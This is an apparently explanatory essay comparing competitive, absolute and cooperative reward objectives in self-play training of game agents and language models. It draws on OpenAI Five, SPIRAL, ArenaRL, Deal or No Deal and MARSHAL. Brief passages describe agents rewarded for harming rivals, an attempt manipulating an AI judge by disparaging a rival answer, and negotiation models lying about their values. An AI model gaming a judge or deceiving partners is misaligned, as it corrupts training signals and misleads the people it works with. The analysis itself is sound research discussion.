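Subtracting c doesn't change the slope, so the relative objective only doubles it. In Go, the absolute objective would give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, while the relative objective would give 1 and −1. A developer who switched to the absolute objective could get the same updates by doubling the learning rate. Often the learning rate doesn't need to change, because the training algorithm already rescales rewards, as it did for OpenAI Five. If the training also includes a penalty for drifting from an earlier model, the developer has to halve the penalty to keep the same balance between it and the reward.

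With n players, the other players' average score is (c − X)/(n − 1), and the agent's score minus that average is

X − (c − X)/(n − 1) = n/(n − 1) × X − c/(n − 1)

The multiplier is 2 for two players and about 1.1 for ten. The agent again learns the same behavior it would have learned from its own score.

This holds only if the developer subtracts the average score of all the other players. Suppose three players have 4 points each, and player A can move 2 points from B to C. The move leaves both A's score and the average of the other two at 4, so A has no reason to make it. But if A's reward is its score minus B's, the move raises that reward from 0 to 2. So in a game with more than two players, a relative objective can reward harming a particular rival even when the total score is constant.

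For Go and chess, though, switching to absolute scores changes nothing, so only replacing the games themselves could have a cost.

In a general-sum game, removing the relative objective takes away the part of the signal that rewarded the agent for lowering its rival's score. It also has an indirect effect that these formulas don't cover, because they hold the rival's policy fixed during each update. In self-play, the rival trains on the new objective too, so it may stop exposing some of the agent's weaknesses, and only experiments can show how much that matters.

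### Selecting the winner rewards risk

Rank-based selection can differ from absolute scoring even in a constant-sum game. Suppose ten players have 5 points each. One can take a gamble with a 40% chance of gaining 5 points from the others and a 60% chance of losing its own 5 points to them. The other nine share the loss or gain equally, so the total stays at 50.

| How the developer rewards or selects the player | If it plays safe | If it gambles |
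| --- | --- | --- |
| Average own score | 5 | 4 |
| Average score minus the others' average | 0 | −1.1 |
| Chance of coming first, with ties broken at random | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of coming in the top two | 20% | 40% |

Gambling lowers both the absolute and the relative reward, but it quadruples the chance of coming first. The other players gain from the gamble on average, so selection here rewards risk rather than harm to them. If the developer copied players in proportion to their scores, the gambler would get fewer copies on average.

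Economists have studied this effect in contests between people. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) notes that in many models, prizes for rank lead to more risk-taking than payment per unit of output, and that the effect should be stronger when fewer contestants win a prize. In the example, keeping the top two players instead of only the winner halves the advantage from gambling.

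Some developers may want the risk. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) proves, for a model in which each player decides when to stop gambling, that giving the whole prize to the winner produces the highest expected result for the top player, even if gambling loses money on average. A developer who needs only one excellent agent might therefore lose something by giving up winner-takes-all selection. Copies of the winner inherit its strategy but not its luck, so the loss would be real if the risk consisted of trying unusual strategies, but not if the winner was merely lucky.

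A developer can reduce the role of luck by ranking players on their average over many games. Over 100 games, the gambler's chance of finishing first falls below 2%. But averaging doesn't remove the incentive to sabotage, because a saboteur can lower its rivals' scores in every game.

Not every use of ranks favours the gambler, either. If the reward falls evenly from 1 for first place to 0 for last, the gambler gets 0.4 on average, while a player that ties with everyone gets 0.5. But ranks don't reflect the size of a win or loss, so a gamble with a 60% chance of gaining a tenth of a point and a 40% chance of losing everything would get an average reward of 0.6 under this rule, even though it lowers the average score from 5 to about 3.

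### Why OpenAI made the Dota 2 rewards zero-sum

OpenAI Five's developers deliberately added a relative term to the reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that they subtracted the enemy team's average reward because anything that benefits one team must hurt the other. When OpenAI (2018) announced the system, it explained that this was to prevent the agents from "finding positive-sum situations".

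The reward table shows why both teams might have learned to avoid fighting. Each hero on the winning team gets 5 for a win, and every hero gets 0.006 per unit of gold. If the teams avoided fighting and every hero collected 1,000 gold, each would earn 6 before the scaling for game time, more than the 5 for winning. After the subtraction, all ten heroes would earn nothing for that gold.

The subtraction corrected a mismatch between the detailed rewards and the goal of winning. If OpenAI had rewarded the agents only for winning, the subtraction would have had no mismatch to correct and would only have changed the scale of the rewards.

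The subtraction also gives the agents earlier feedback about defence. When a team destroys one of the enemy's outer towers, each of its heroes gets 2.25, so the team's average rises by 2.25 and every enemy hero's reward falls by the same amount. A team that saves its tower avoids that loss immediately, instead of finding out at the end of the game whether saving it helped. The developers could have given the same feedback without the subtraction by penalising a team for losing its own tower, as they already penalised heroes for their own deaths.

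Another way to deal with the gold would have been strict potential-based shaping, which gives an agent credit for reaching a promising state and takes the credit back when it leaves. This doesn't change which policy is best, so collecting gold peacefully could not become more attractive than winning. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes OpenAI's rewards as loosely modelled on this technique, but they don't have that guarantee, partly because heroes keep their reward for gold after spending or losing the gold.

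OpenAI tested how much the detailed rewards contributed. In an earlier one-on-one version of the game, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly. It reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating based on match results, compared with 90 for the best agent with detailed rewards. In a small test of the five-a-side game, agents without the detailed rewards still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but needed much more experience.

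These experiments show that frequent feedback helps a lot. They don't show that the subtraction helps, because removing the detailed rewards also leaves the subtraction with nothing to correct. A direct test would remove only the subtraction and keep the rewards for gold, towers and health. The agents might then learn to farm peacefully, but that would be a failure of the reward design, not evidence that they needed to value the other team's losses to improve.

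### Improving opponents against fixed ones

SPIRAL tests more directly whether opponents need to improve. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model through self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a negotiation game. The model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7.

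*SPIRAL* then replaced the model's copy with a fixed opponent and kept the games and rewards the same. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Against two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model learned at first but then levelled off, and it gained less than from self-play. *SPIRAL* attributes this to the model finding a particular opponent's weaknesses, which doesn't teach it to reason better.

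The win rates help narrow down the explanation. The self-play figures are for games against the version from 16 steps earlier, and the variances exclude draws.

| Training step | Win rate against fixed Gemini | Variance p(1 − p) | Win rate in self-play | Variance p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0% | 0 | 52.3% | 0.249 |
| 128 | 37.5% | 0.234 | 51.7% | 0.250 |
| 384 | 62.5% | 0.234 | 50.9% | 0.250 |

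At the start, the model lost every game to Gemini, so it could learn nothing from comparing wins with losses. By step 128, the variance in its results was nearly as high as in self-play, and at step 384 it was just as high. A shortage of informative results therefore can't explain the later gap, which must have another cause, such as what the model had to learn to win.

The smaller gains on the reasoning tests are better evidence that the model was exploiting Gemini's quirks than the 62.5% win rate is, because a player that had become better in general would also win more. The comparison with self-play is also weakened by two other differences. Gemini was far too strong at first, which wasted early training, and each game of self-play gives the learner two sets of moves to learn from instead of one. Training against a frozen copy of the model would avoid the mismatch in strength at the start.

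*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen et al., 2025) ran a similar test with a model that writes questions for itself. As proposer, the model receives an answer and uses a search engine to write a difficult question that leads to it. As solver, it has to find the answer by searching. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average success rate, so the two roles play a constant-sum game. To stop the proposer from writing impossible questions, the method keeps only those that the solver can answer when it sees the proposer's search results.

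With a fixed proposer, the solver levelled off near a 90% success rate and overfitted to that proposer's questions. Training both roles gave better results. A shortage of informative failures may well have mattered with the fixed proposer, because the variance in outcomes at a 90% success rate is only 0.09.

Fixed opponents can still teach useful skills. *GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on games against a fixed Qwen3-14B. After a 7-billion-parameter model trained on noughts and crosses alone, its success rate in the game rose from 40% to 78%, and its average on tests of broader abilities rose from 53.4 to 56.3. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 1% to 75% in the game and from 27.1 to 35.0 on the tests. The choice of opponent mainly affected performance in the game the model trained on.

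The smaller model's progress also shows that a model can improve even if it loses almost every game at first. An improving opponent seems to matter most once the learner has learned what it can from a fixed one, and how soon that happens depends on the opponent and the game.

Neither SPIRAL nor Search Self-play varied λ. Varying it would have made no difference in most of their games, but SPIRAL's negotiation game may be an exception. A negotiation can normally leave both sides better off, yet SPIRAL records only a win, a loss or a draw. Rewarding each player for what it gained from the deal would have kept the improving opponent and removed the reward for the other player's loss.

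### Ranking as a way to measure quality

Ranking can also help when there is no opponent. Many tasks, such as planning a trip or writing a research report, have no answer that a program can check, so developers often ask another language model to score the results. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) found that these scores become less informative as the model being trained improves. A judge might give every answer between 0.8 and 0.9, and its scores for the same answer can vary about as much as its scores for different ones.

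GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the true quality of the answers and the judge's random error both have a standard deviation of 0.02. The correlation between score and quality is then about 0.71. If the answers become more alike and the standard deviation of their quality falls to 0.005, the correlation falls to about 0.24. GRPO still rescales the scores to the same standard deviation, so the updates stay about as large but contain more noise.

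ArenaRL asks the judge to compare answers instead. For each task, it works as follows:

1. The model makes 16 separate attempts, one of them using its most likely choice at every step.
2. The judge compares that attempt with each of the others, which gives a rough ranking.
3. The attempts enter a knockout tournament, with the rough ranking used to keep the strongest apart in the early rounds.
4. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 − rank/15, where the best has rank 0 and the worst has rank 15.
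5. The algorithm standardises these rewards and updates the model as GRPO would.

The judge compares each pair of attempts in both orders to reduce the effect of reading order. The tournament needs 30 pairings, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. In a test with eight attempts, the tournament did almost as well as comparing every pair, with win rates of 32.5% and 32.9% respectively on travel planning.

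The rewards always have the same spread, however good the model gets, much as evenly matched players always win half their games. But a constant spread does not guarantee a useful training signal. If all 16 answers were equally good, the judge would still have to put them in some order, and the model would learn from noise. Ranking helps only to the extent that the judge detects differences side by side that it misses when scoring answers one at a time.

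This use of ranking gives the model no reason to harm another agent. The attempts come from the same network, and none can see the others, take their resources or interrupt them. An attempt can rise in the ranking only if the judge rates it more highly. Its reward depends on the quality of the other attempts, but it can't affect that quality, so the others act as a baseline.

The judge could create a loophole because it reads two attempts together. One attempt could include text that makes the other look worse, such as a warning against a common alternative plan. The rival's score would then depend on the agent's actions after all. The agent would be trying to manipulate the judge rather than sabotaging the rival's work, and a developer could test for this by removing such remarks and checking whether the verdict changes.

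### How much of ArenaRL's gain comes from ranking

ArenaRL did much better than GRPO with the same judge. Excluding ties, two judges preferred ArenaRL's output to a reference output 41.8% of the time on travel planning, compared with 16.4% for GRPO. On research tasks, the figures were 64.3% and 25.2%.

The two methods differ in more than ranking, though. ArenaRL's judge sees the model's reasoning and its use of tools, while GRPO's judge sees only the final answer. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, help to separate these by testing two methods that compare final answers only. Writing-Zero compares each answer with a randomly chosen reference, and Pref-GRPO compares every pair. All the methods below start from the same kind of supervised training:

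| Method | What the judge sees | Travel planning | Research tasks | Research tasks with a valid answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training only | – | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO | One final answer | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| Writing-Zero | Two final answers | 25.8% | 40.1% | 88% |
| Pref-GRPO | Two final answers | 32.2% | 47.3% | 96% |
| ArenaRL | Two attempts, including reasoning and tool use | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

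Pref-GRPO closes more than half of the gap between GRPO and ArenaRL on both sets of tasks, although its judge is not given the reasoning. This suggests that a large part of ArenaRL's advantage over GRPO comes from comparing answers, and that judging the whole attempt may account for much of the rest.

Part of the advantage may come from extra judging. For eight tasks with 16 attempts each, GRPO calls the judge 128 times, ArenaRL 240 times and Pref-GRPO 960 times. With 960 calls, GRPO could score every answer seven or eight times and average the scores, which would cut the judge's random error by almost two thirds. Giving GRPO those extra calls would make the comparison fairer, although averaging wouldn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

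GRPO's results are also surprisingly poor. On travel planning it didn't improve on the supervised model, and on research tasks it produced a valid answer less often. Models frequently filled their context window, the amount of text they can handle at once, before finishing. The 25.2% covers only the 17% of tasks that GRPO's model completed. ArenaRL's advantage on research tasks therefore comes partly from learning to finish them, which a developer might also achieve with a simple penalty for failing to answer.

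The tests may also favour ArenaRL. Qwen3-Max was the judge during training and one of the two judges in the evaluation, which compared pairs of attempts, as ArenaRL's training did. GRPO trained with the same judge, but on scores. Two results make it less likely that this overlap explains all of ArenaRL's advantage. The judges agreed with human evaluators 73.9% of the time, and ArenaRL also beat GRPO on writing tests that used scores instead of comparisons, though by a smaller margin (an average of 80.3 against 73.6).

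ArenaFlow adds more detailed feedback to the same kind of tournament. The judge also identifies the steps that decided each comparison, which the algorithm reinforces more strongly, and describes useful strategies, which the system stores for later tasks. Without prior supervised training, ArenaFlow reached 55.4% on travel planning, compared with 35.9% for ArenaRL. Its score fell to 48.6% without the extra credit for decisive steps and to 41.2% without the stored strategies. Both methods rank attempts in the same way, so the further gain came from feedback about why attempts succeeded rather than from a change in the reward for beating other attempts.

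## Experiments that compare competitive, absolute and cooperative objectives

Testing the effect of the objective requires changing it for all the agents, keeping the game and training method the same, and comparing the agents on a common measure. Liao and colleagues came close to this with Deal or No Deal, the negotiation game for which they wrote the formula with λ.

### One negotiation at three values of λ

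Two players divide five to seven objects, and neither knows how much the other values each object. They exchange messages until one submits a private list of the objects it wants, and the other must then submit a list too. They reach a deal only if the two lists add up to the whole set.

Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, which in early 2024 was the most capable model that the public could fine-tune. In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games. The algorithm kept each player's record of a game only if that player's reward was above average, then trained the model to imitate those records. The researchers ran up to ten rounds each at λ = 0, 1 and −1.

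Training worked well for the absolute and welfare objectives:

| | Absolute (λ = 0) | Welfare (λ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward with a copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Average reward with a person | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Games with a copy that ended in a deal | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Games with a person that ended in a deal | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |

The welfare rewards are higher mainly because they count both players' points. Two copies trained on the absolute objective earned 11.6 points together (twice 5.8), and two trained on the welfare objective earned 12.1, out of a highest possible average of 15. So the choice between these two objectives made little difference to their combined points.

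At λ = −1, self-play rewards always average zero, so the researchers instead tested the model in 100 games against GPT-4 after each round, and it didn't improve. In preliminary games with people, it failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time. Since the maximum score in a game is 10, its average score with people must have been about 0.5 at most, compared with 4.9 for the model trained on the absolute objective.

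Taken at face value, this means that dropping the relative objective would have cost the developer nothing and gained a lot. But the strictly competitive version had problems that a relative objective wouldn't cause in every game. Suppose a deal gives one player 6 points and the other 4. These are their rewards, compared with zero for both if they fail to agree:

| λ | Reward for the player with 6 points | Reward for the player with 4 points |
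| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 |

At λ = −1, the second player does better by refusing. Any unequal deal leaves one player worse off than no deal, and an equal deal benefits neither. The players also have little reason to talk, because messages don't help fully rational players in a two-player zero-sum game. But both players still want this deal at any λ above about −0.67, including −0.5. Liao and colleagues tested no values between −1 and 0, so a milder relative objective might have trained just as well as the absolute one.

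The algorithm also had fewer examples to learn from. With deals in 6.8% of games, the first round produces about 34 deals. Under the absolute and welfare objectives, both players usually score above average when they agree, so the algorithm can keep up to 68 records. At λ = −1, it can keep at most one record per deal, and none if the players tie. The researchers therefore relaxed the rule for this version to keep records from tied deals as well. This makes the comparison less controlled, because the selection rule changed along with λ and the new rule encouraged agreement for its own sake, which the relative objective does not reward.

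The model picked up a habit of listing the objects that the *other* player should get. Suppose the players agree to split three books so that the model gets two and its partner gets one. The model then lists one book. If its partner is a copy with the same habit, the partner lists two, the lists add up to three, and the deal goes through. A human partner lists one book as agreed, so the lists add up to only two and both players get nothing. Liao and colleagues attribute the habit to how few successes the model had to imitate. A stronger starting model, or an algorithm that learned from graded rewards, might have avoided it.

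The successful versions also learned less about negotiation than one might infer from their scores. Under the absolute objective, the average reward and the share of games that ended in a deal both rose about fourteenfold, so the increase in deals could account for nearly all of the gain. Rewards in games with people tended to rise from round to round (a correlation of 0.29), but the trend disappeared among games that ended in a deal (−0.04). The model had learned to follow the rules and remember which objects were on the table, but it still missed many better deals. Only 49% of its games with people ended in a deal that neither side could have improved without hurting the other.

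Under the welfare objective, rewards rose about seventeenfold and deals about thirteenfold, so the deals probably got better too. This is likely because the players had no motive to hide what they wanted, and the model often told its partner exactly what each object was worth to it. That made the conversations longer, and people sometimes missed part of a long message and submitted a list that didn't match. This may help explain why the welfare version reached fewer deals with people than the absolute version.

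Liao and colleagues also checked for harmful habits by having GPT-4 look for messages in which a player lied about its values, proposed an impossible split or contradicted what it had agreed. In self-play, the share of such messages fell from 27% to 6% under the absolute objective and from 24% to 4% under the welfare objective. Rewarding an agent for its own score gave it some reason to bluff, but the benefit of being understood evidently outweighed this.

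### Competitive and cooperative games for the same model

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, compared competition with cooperation by changing the game instead of λ. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on three games:

- Noughts and crosses, which is competitive and hides nothing from the players.
- Kuhn Poker, which is competitive and played with only three cards.
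- Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to help each other play cards in the right order. Both players get a point for every card they play correctly, up to a maximum of four.

A fourth copy, the generalist, trained on all three games. Absolute and relative objectives coincide in the competitive games, and absolute and welfare objectives coincide in Mini Hanabi. The experiment can therefore provide some evidence about replacing competitive games with cooperative ones, but none about removing a relative term from the reward.

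The researchers then tested the models on seven sets of mathematics and science questions. Each model answered alone, then as part of a debate before a judge, and then in AutoGen, a system in which several agents work on an answer together. These are the average scores:

| Training | Alone | Debate | AutoGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Noughts and crosses | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
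| Kuhn Poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

When the models worked alone, the result for the cooperative game, Mini Hanabi, fell between those for the two competitive games, poker and noughts and crosses. The competitive games differed from each other by 2.2 points, more than either differed from Mini Hanabi, so the choice of game apparently mattered at least as much as whether it was competitive.

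Even these gaps may be mostly noise. The model trained on noughts and crosses leads the one trained on Mini Hanabi only because of the AMC, a set of 40 problems from a school mathematics competition, on which it answered 31 correctly and the Mini Hanabi model answered 26. Without that test, the Mini Hanabi model would have had the slightly higher average.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for teamwork. The debate scores fit this conclusion, but the AutoGen scores fit it less well because the poker model scored the same as the Hanabi model.

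Their better evidence is a version of the generalist trained with the same algorithm on only the two competitive games. It scored 75.24 in debate, close to the full generalist's 75.96, but only 80.34 in AutoGen, compared with 82.15. The researchers conclude that cooperative tasks require training on cooperative games, not just more data. To establish that, they would have needed to add a third competitive game instead of Mini Hanabi. The model trained on poker alone scored 81.54 in AutoGen, so adding noughts and crosses seems to have lowered the score by 1.2 points. If that drop is chance variation between training runs, much of the 1.8-point difference attributed to Mini Hanabi could be as well.

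A good part of the transfer between games may also have come from shorter, better-formatted output. The model trained only on noughts and crosses, which has no hints or hidden cards, earned about 50% of the maximum score in Mini Hanabi, compared with 30% before training and 56% for the model trained on Mini Hanabi itself. The rewards in all the games included a large penalty for badly formatted moves and a small bonus for brief answers. When the researchers removed the bonus, the noughts-and-crosses model's score in Mini Hanabi fell to 38%, and the share of games it lost by writing too much rose from 10% to 20%. As in Deal or No Deal, some of the gain came from finishing the game properly, which a model can learn under any objective.

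The learning algorithm can also distort a comparison of objectives. Yuan and colleagues trained another generalist on the same three games with the method from SPIRAL, which was developed for zero-sum games and gives every move in a game the same credit for the final result. It scored 48% in noughts and crosses, compared with 53% for the generalist trained with their own method, which gives each move credit only for the rewards that follow it. But in Mini Hanabi it scored 25%, below the untrained model, while the generalist trained with their own method scored 54%. A researcher who had tried only SPIRAL's method might have concluded that cooperative self-play teaches nothing.

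### A fixed opponent instead of a copy

Yuan and colleagues also kept the competitive objective and took away the improving opponent. In noughts and crosses, the fixed opponent was a search program that simulates 100 continuations before each move. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and, for the competitive games, average the results of moving first and second:

| Test game | Trained by self-play | Trained against the fixed program |
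| --- | --- | --- |
| Noughts and crosses | 53.7 | 65.0 |
| Connect Four | 22.8 | 13.0 |
| Kuhn Poker | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| Leduc Hold'em (a larger poker game) | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 |
| Simple Hanabi (a larger version) | 29.8 | 12.2 |

Training with the fixed program produced a model that was better at noughts and crosses but worse at Connect Four, the most similar of the other games. The untrained model scored about 16 at Connect Four, so this training seems to have made the model slightly worse at that game.

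The first row overstates the benefit of training against a fixed program, because the model was tested against the same program it had trained against. Against a stronger version that simulates 1,000 continuations, its lead shrank from 11 points to 3, but it still led, so it had learned something about noughts and crosses beyond one opponent's weaknesses. It also did better at Kuhn Poker than the self-play model. Yuan and colleagues describe the fixed-opponent models as overfitted, which is fair for Connect Four and Hanabi but not for every game in the table.

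The poker version failed much more severely. After training against a fixed poker player, the model scored slightly worse at Kuhn Poker than the self-play model and zero at every other game. It lost every test game of noughts and crosses, although the untrained model had won or drawn a fair number. A badly formatted move loses the game at once, so the model had probably stopped producing valid moves for anything but poker.

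The choice of opponent may have contributed to this. The fixed poker player followed a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Such a player often makes its opponent's choices equally good. In Kuhn Poker, each player puts in one chip and may then bet one more. If the first player holds the lowest card and passes, it loses its chip. If it bluffs by betting, the equilibrium player calls just often enough that the bluff also loses one chip on average. The model gains nothing by learning to prefer one choice over the other, so much of the variation in its reward is luck. It might have learned more from a weaker fixed opponent whose mistakes it could learn to exploit.

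Both sides of this comparison used the same zero-sum rewards, so a relative term can't explain self-play's advantage at Connect Four and Hanabi. That advantage must come from facing a copy that improves, or from some other difference between a copy and a search program, such as that a copy starts out as weak as the learner.

### Evolving automata

A pretrained language model already has many skills, so it is hard to tell whether self-play taught it a new one or elicited one it already had. Evolutionary simulations can start with almost no skills. Moran and Pollack (2017), in *Effects of Cooperative and Competitive Coevolution on Complexity in a Linguistic Prediction Game*, evolved finite state automata. A finite state automaton is a very simple program that has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them depending on its input. Two states are enough to alternate between 0 and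 1 forever, and more states allow longer or more conditional patterns.

Predicting another automaton can be competitive or cooperative. Suppose two automata each output 0 or 1 at every step. If one scores when the outputs match and the other scores when they differ, each has to predict its opponent while staying unpredictable. If both score when the outputs match, each benefits from being predictable.

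Moran and Pollack simulated several species linked by competitive and cooperative relationships and measured how complex the automata became. Mutation alone can add states, so they compared the results with genetic drift, which is change without selection. Pure competition and pure cooperation both increased complexity faster than drift, and a mixture of the two increased it significantly more than either. A mixture also did best in a later version of the game with noise.

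The competitive scores in the matching example always add up to one, so this finding too is relevant to replacing zero-sum games, not to removing a relative term from the reward. If it holds for neural networks, a developer would lose something by replacing every competitive game with a cooperative one or by training only on competitive games. The MARSHAL generalist, which trained on both kinds and had the highest average in debate and AutoGen, is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

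Later analysis of the prediction game, however, found that much of the automata's structure could be complex without making them more capable. In a related game, growth depended on the details of the game, the programs and the selection method. Wolfram (2026), in *Games between Programs*, reports that in his minimal models of evolution and machine learning, programs selected for a simple, fixed goal usually end up behaving in complex ways. To show that competition or cooperation adds something, an experimenter would therefore have to compare them with a fixed goal as well as with drift.

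An older experiment shows that changing a single reward value can have a large effect. Osawa (2014), in *Intelligence Arms Race*, evolved automata that played three versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In all three, a player that defected against a cooperator got 7 points and the cooperator lost 3. If both defected, each lost 1. Only the reward for mutual cooperation differed. Two players could also take turns exploiting each other, earning each an average of (7 − 3)/2 = 2 points per move.

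| Reward for mutual cooperation | Best plan for a pair | What evolved in 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Always cooperate | Simple automata in every run |
| 2 | Cooperate or take turns | Simple automata in 92 runs, and extra but unused structure in 8 |
| 1 | Take turns | Complex automata in 43 runs |

In those 43 runs, the automata finished with an average of 378 connections between states. They used only about 27 of these in play, so raw size is a poor measure of complexity. The part they used was still clearly more complex than anything that evolved in the other two games.

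Most of the remaining 57 runs got stuck on strategies that cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for ever. These strategies earned about 1 point per move, half of what taking turns would have earned, but any automaton that started taking turns triggered permanent defection by its opponents. Private conventions trap agents in cooperative self-play in much the same way.

Osawa used rank-based selection in all three games, so ranking can't explain why complexity grew in only one of them. In every generation, the lowest-ranked of 50 automata died and the top two produced a child. Complexity probably grew in that one game because it rewarded taking turns, which is harder to learn than simply cooperating. Ranking still allowed cooperation, because two automata that helped each other could both outrank the other 48. If the reward had been the difference between the two players'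 scores in each match, taking turns and constant cooperation would both have averaged zero, and pairs would have gained nothing by learning to take turns.

### How long the agents trained

The language model experiments were too short to show what happens after the easy gains are over, which is what defenders of self-play care about most. Liao and colleagues ran at most ten rounds, or 5,000 games, for each objective. By then, scores had levelled off or begun to fall. When playing with people, the welfare version did best before the tenth round.

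A small set of examples could replace most of that training. After Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 successful games between people, it scored 4.8 with human partners under the absolute objective, almost the same as the 4.9 it reached through self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play then raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. Under the welfare objective, the score of a model that started with examples from GPT-4 rose from 11.0 to 11.7 and then fell to 10.5. Neither objective produced anything like the long sequence of new strategies in hide-and-seek.

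Yuan and colleagues trained each specialist for 200 steps, using 128 records of play per step, or 25,600 in all, far fewer than the millions of games in hide-and-seek. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a language model starts with much more knowledge. The training schedule also reduced the learning rate to zero by the last step, so the models would have stopped improving at that point under any objective.

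The games also limit how much an agent can improve. Perfect play in noughts and crosses always leads to a draw, Kuhn Poker has three cards, and the maximum score in Mini Hanabi is four. Experiments in games this small can measure how quickly an objective leads to near-optimal play, but they can't show whether an absolute objective's early lead would keep growing or a relative objective would eventually overtake it.

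## Whether any of these curricula continues without limit

Self-play on a game as simple as noughts and crosses inevitably stops teaching the player anything new. Defenders of self-play hope that a richer game would allow learning to continue, and defenders of other curricula hope that a model that writes its own tasks would do the same. Comparing the two requires a definition of a learning process that continues without limit.

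### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as successive versions of a Go program. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the average error of that prediction. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

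- **Novelty.** There is always something less predictable further ahead. For every t and every T > t, some T′ > T has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability.** Seeing more of the sequence always helps. Whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Here are three made-up error formulas:

| Error ℓ(t, T) | Novel? | Learnable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T − t | Yes | Yes |
| 1 + 1/t | No | Yes |
| T | Yes | No |

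The second formula describes a system like a television showing static, an example from Hughes and colleagues. The observer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, but later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The third describes a system that keeps getting stranger in ways its past doesn't explain.

Neither condition involves skill, so a system could meet both by producing ever more surprising agents that never become more capable. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose which features to predict. For the argument about self-play, the relevant features are the tasks an agent can do.

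Hughes and colleagues also distinguish infinite open-endedness from finite open-endedness, which lasts only for some period. Their example of the finite kind is AdA, an agent that learned from 25 billion task variants in a 3D world, with training focused on those it could learn most from. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. A bigger network and a larger set of tasks each widened the range of environments it could handle, so both network size and the task set seem to have limited its progress. They expect POET, which evolves terrains alongside the agents that cross them, to stop once its agents can cross every terrain it can represent.

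"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" counts AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. But the paper also calls AlphaGo narrow and says that self-play of this kind can't by itself lead to new science. Go also has a finite number of positions, so there is a perfect way to play that no further training could improve. A more practical question is how long each kind of curriculum lasts and what stops it.

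### Winning in circles

Competition can stall even when every game gives the agent something to learn from. For example, an agent might play rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each while training against a copy of itself. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The agent wins 28% of its games, loses 28% and draws the rest, so its reward has a substantial variance of 0.56. Against this opponent, paper earns 0.4 per game on average, rock earns 0 and scissors −0.4, so the agent can also learn from the reward which moves do better.

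So the agent shifts towards paper. Once it plays paper 60% of the time, its copy is vulnerable to scissors, so the agent shifts towards scissors and then back towards rock. Each version beats the previous one by an average of 0.16 points per game, and the fourth is identical to the first. They all average zero against an opponent that chooses at random. The sequence also fails the novelty condition, since an observer who has watched one cycle can predict the rest.

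Most games are not like this all the way through. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every agent v has a rating f(v) and its average score against any agent w is just the difference in ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

A game is cyclic if every agent's scores average zero across all opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors. Any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is provably the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

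Suppose there are three possible agents, and each cell gives the average score of the agent in that row against the agent in that column:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −4 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The averages serve as the ratings. Subtracting the differences in rating from the scores leaves the cyclic part:

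| Pairing | Score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B against A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C against B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A against C | 1 | −2 | 3 |

Self-play that starts from A finds B, which beats A, and then C, which beats B. These two steps take it from the lowest-rated agent to the highest-rated. But only A beats C, so the next step returns it to A.

Past opponents help by changing what the learner gains from that last step. Against an equal mix of A, B and C, agent C scores 1 and agent A scores −1, so going back to A would lower the learner's score. It can raise its score by finding a fourth agent that keeps C's advantage over B and repairs C's weakness against A.

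Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on highly cyclic games in which players divide limited resources between several contests. Training each new agent against a population weighted by a Nash equilibrium worked about as well as training it against the whole population equally, and far better than plain self-play. The best method encouraged agents to build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses. Developers have to be careful about which past agents they discard, though. In a pool that contains only rock and paper, rock looks useless because no agent has discovered scissors yet.

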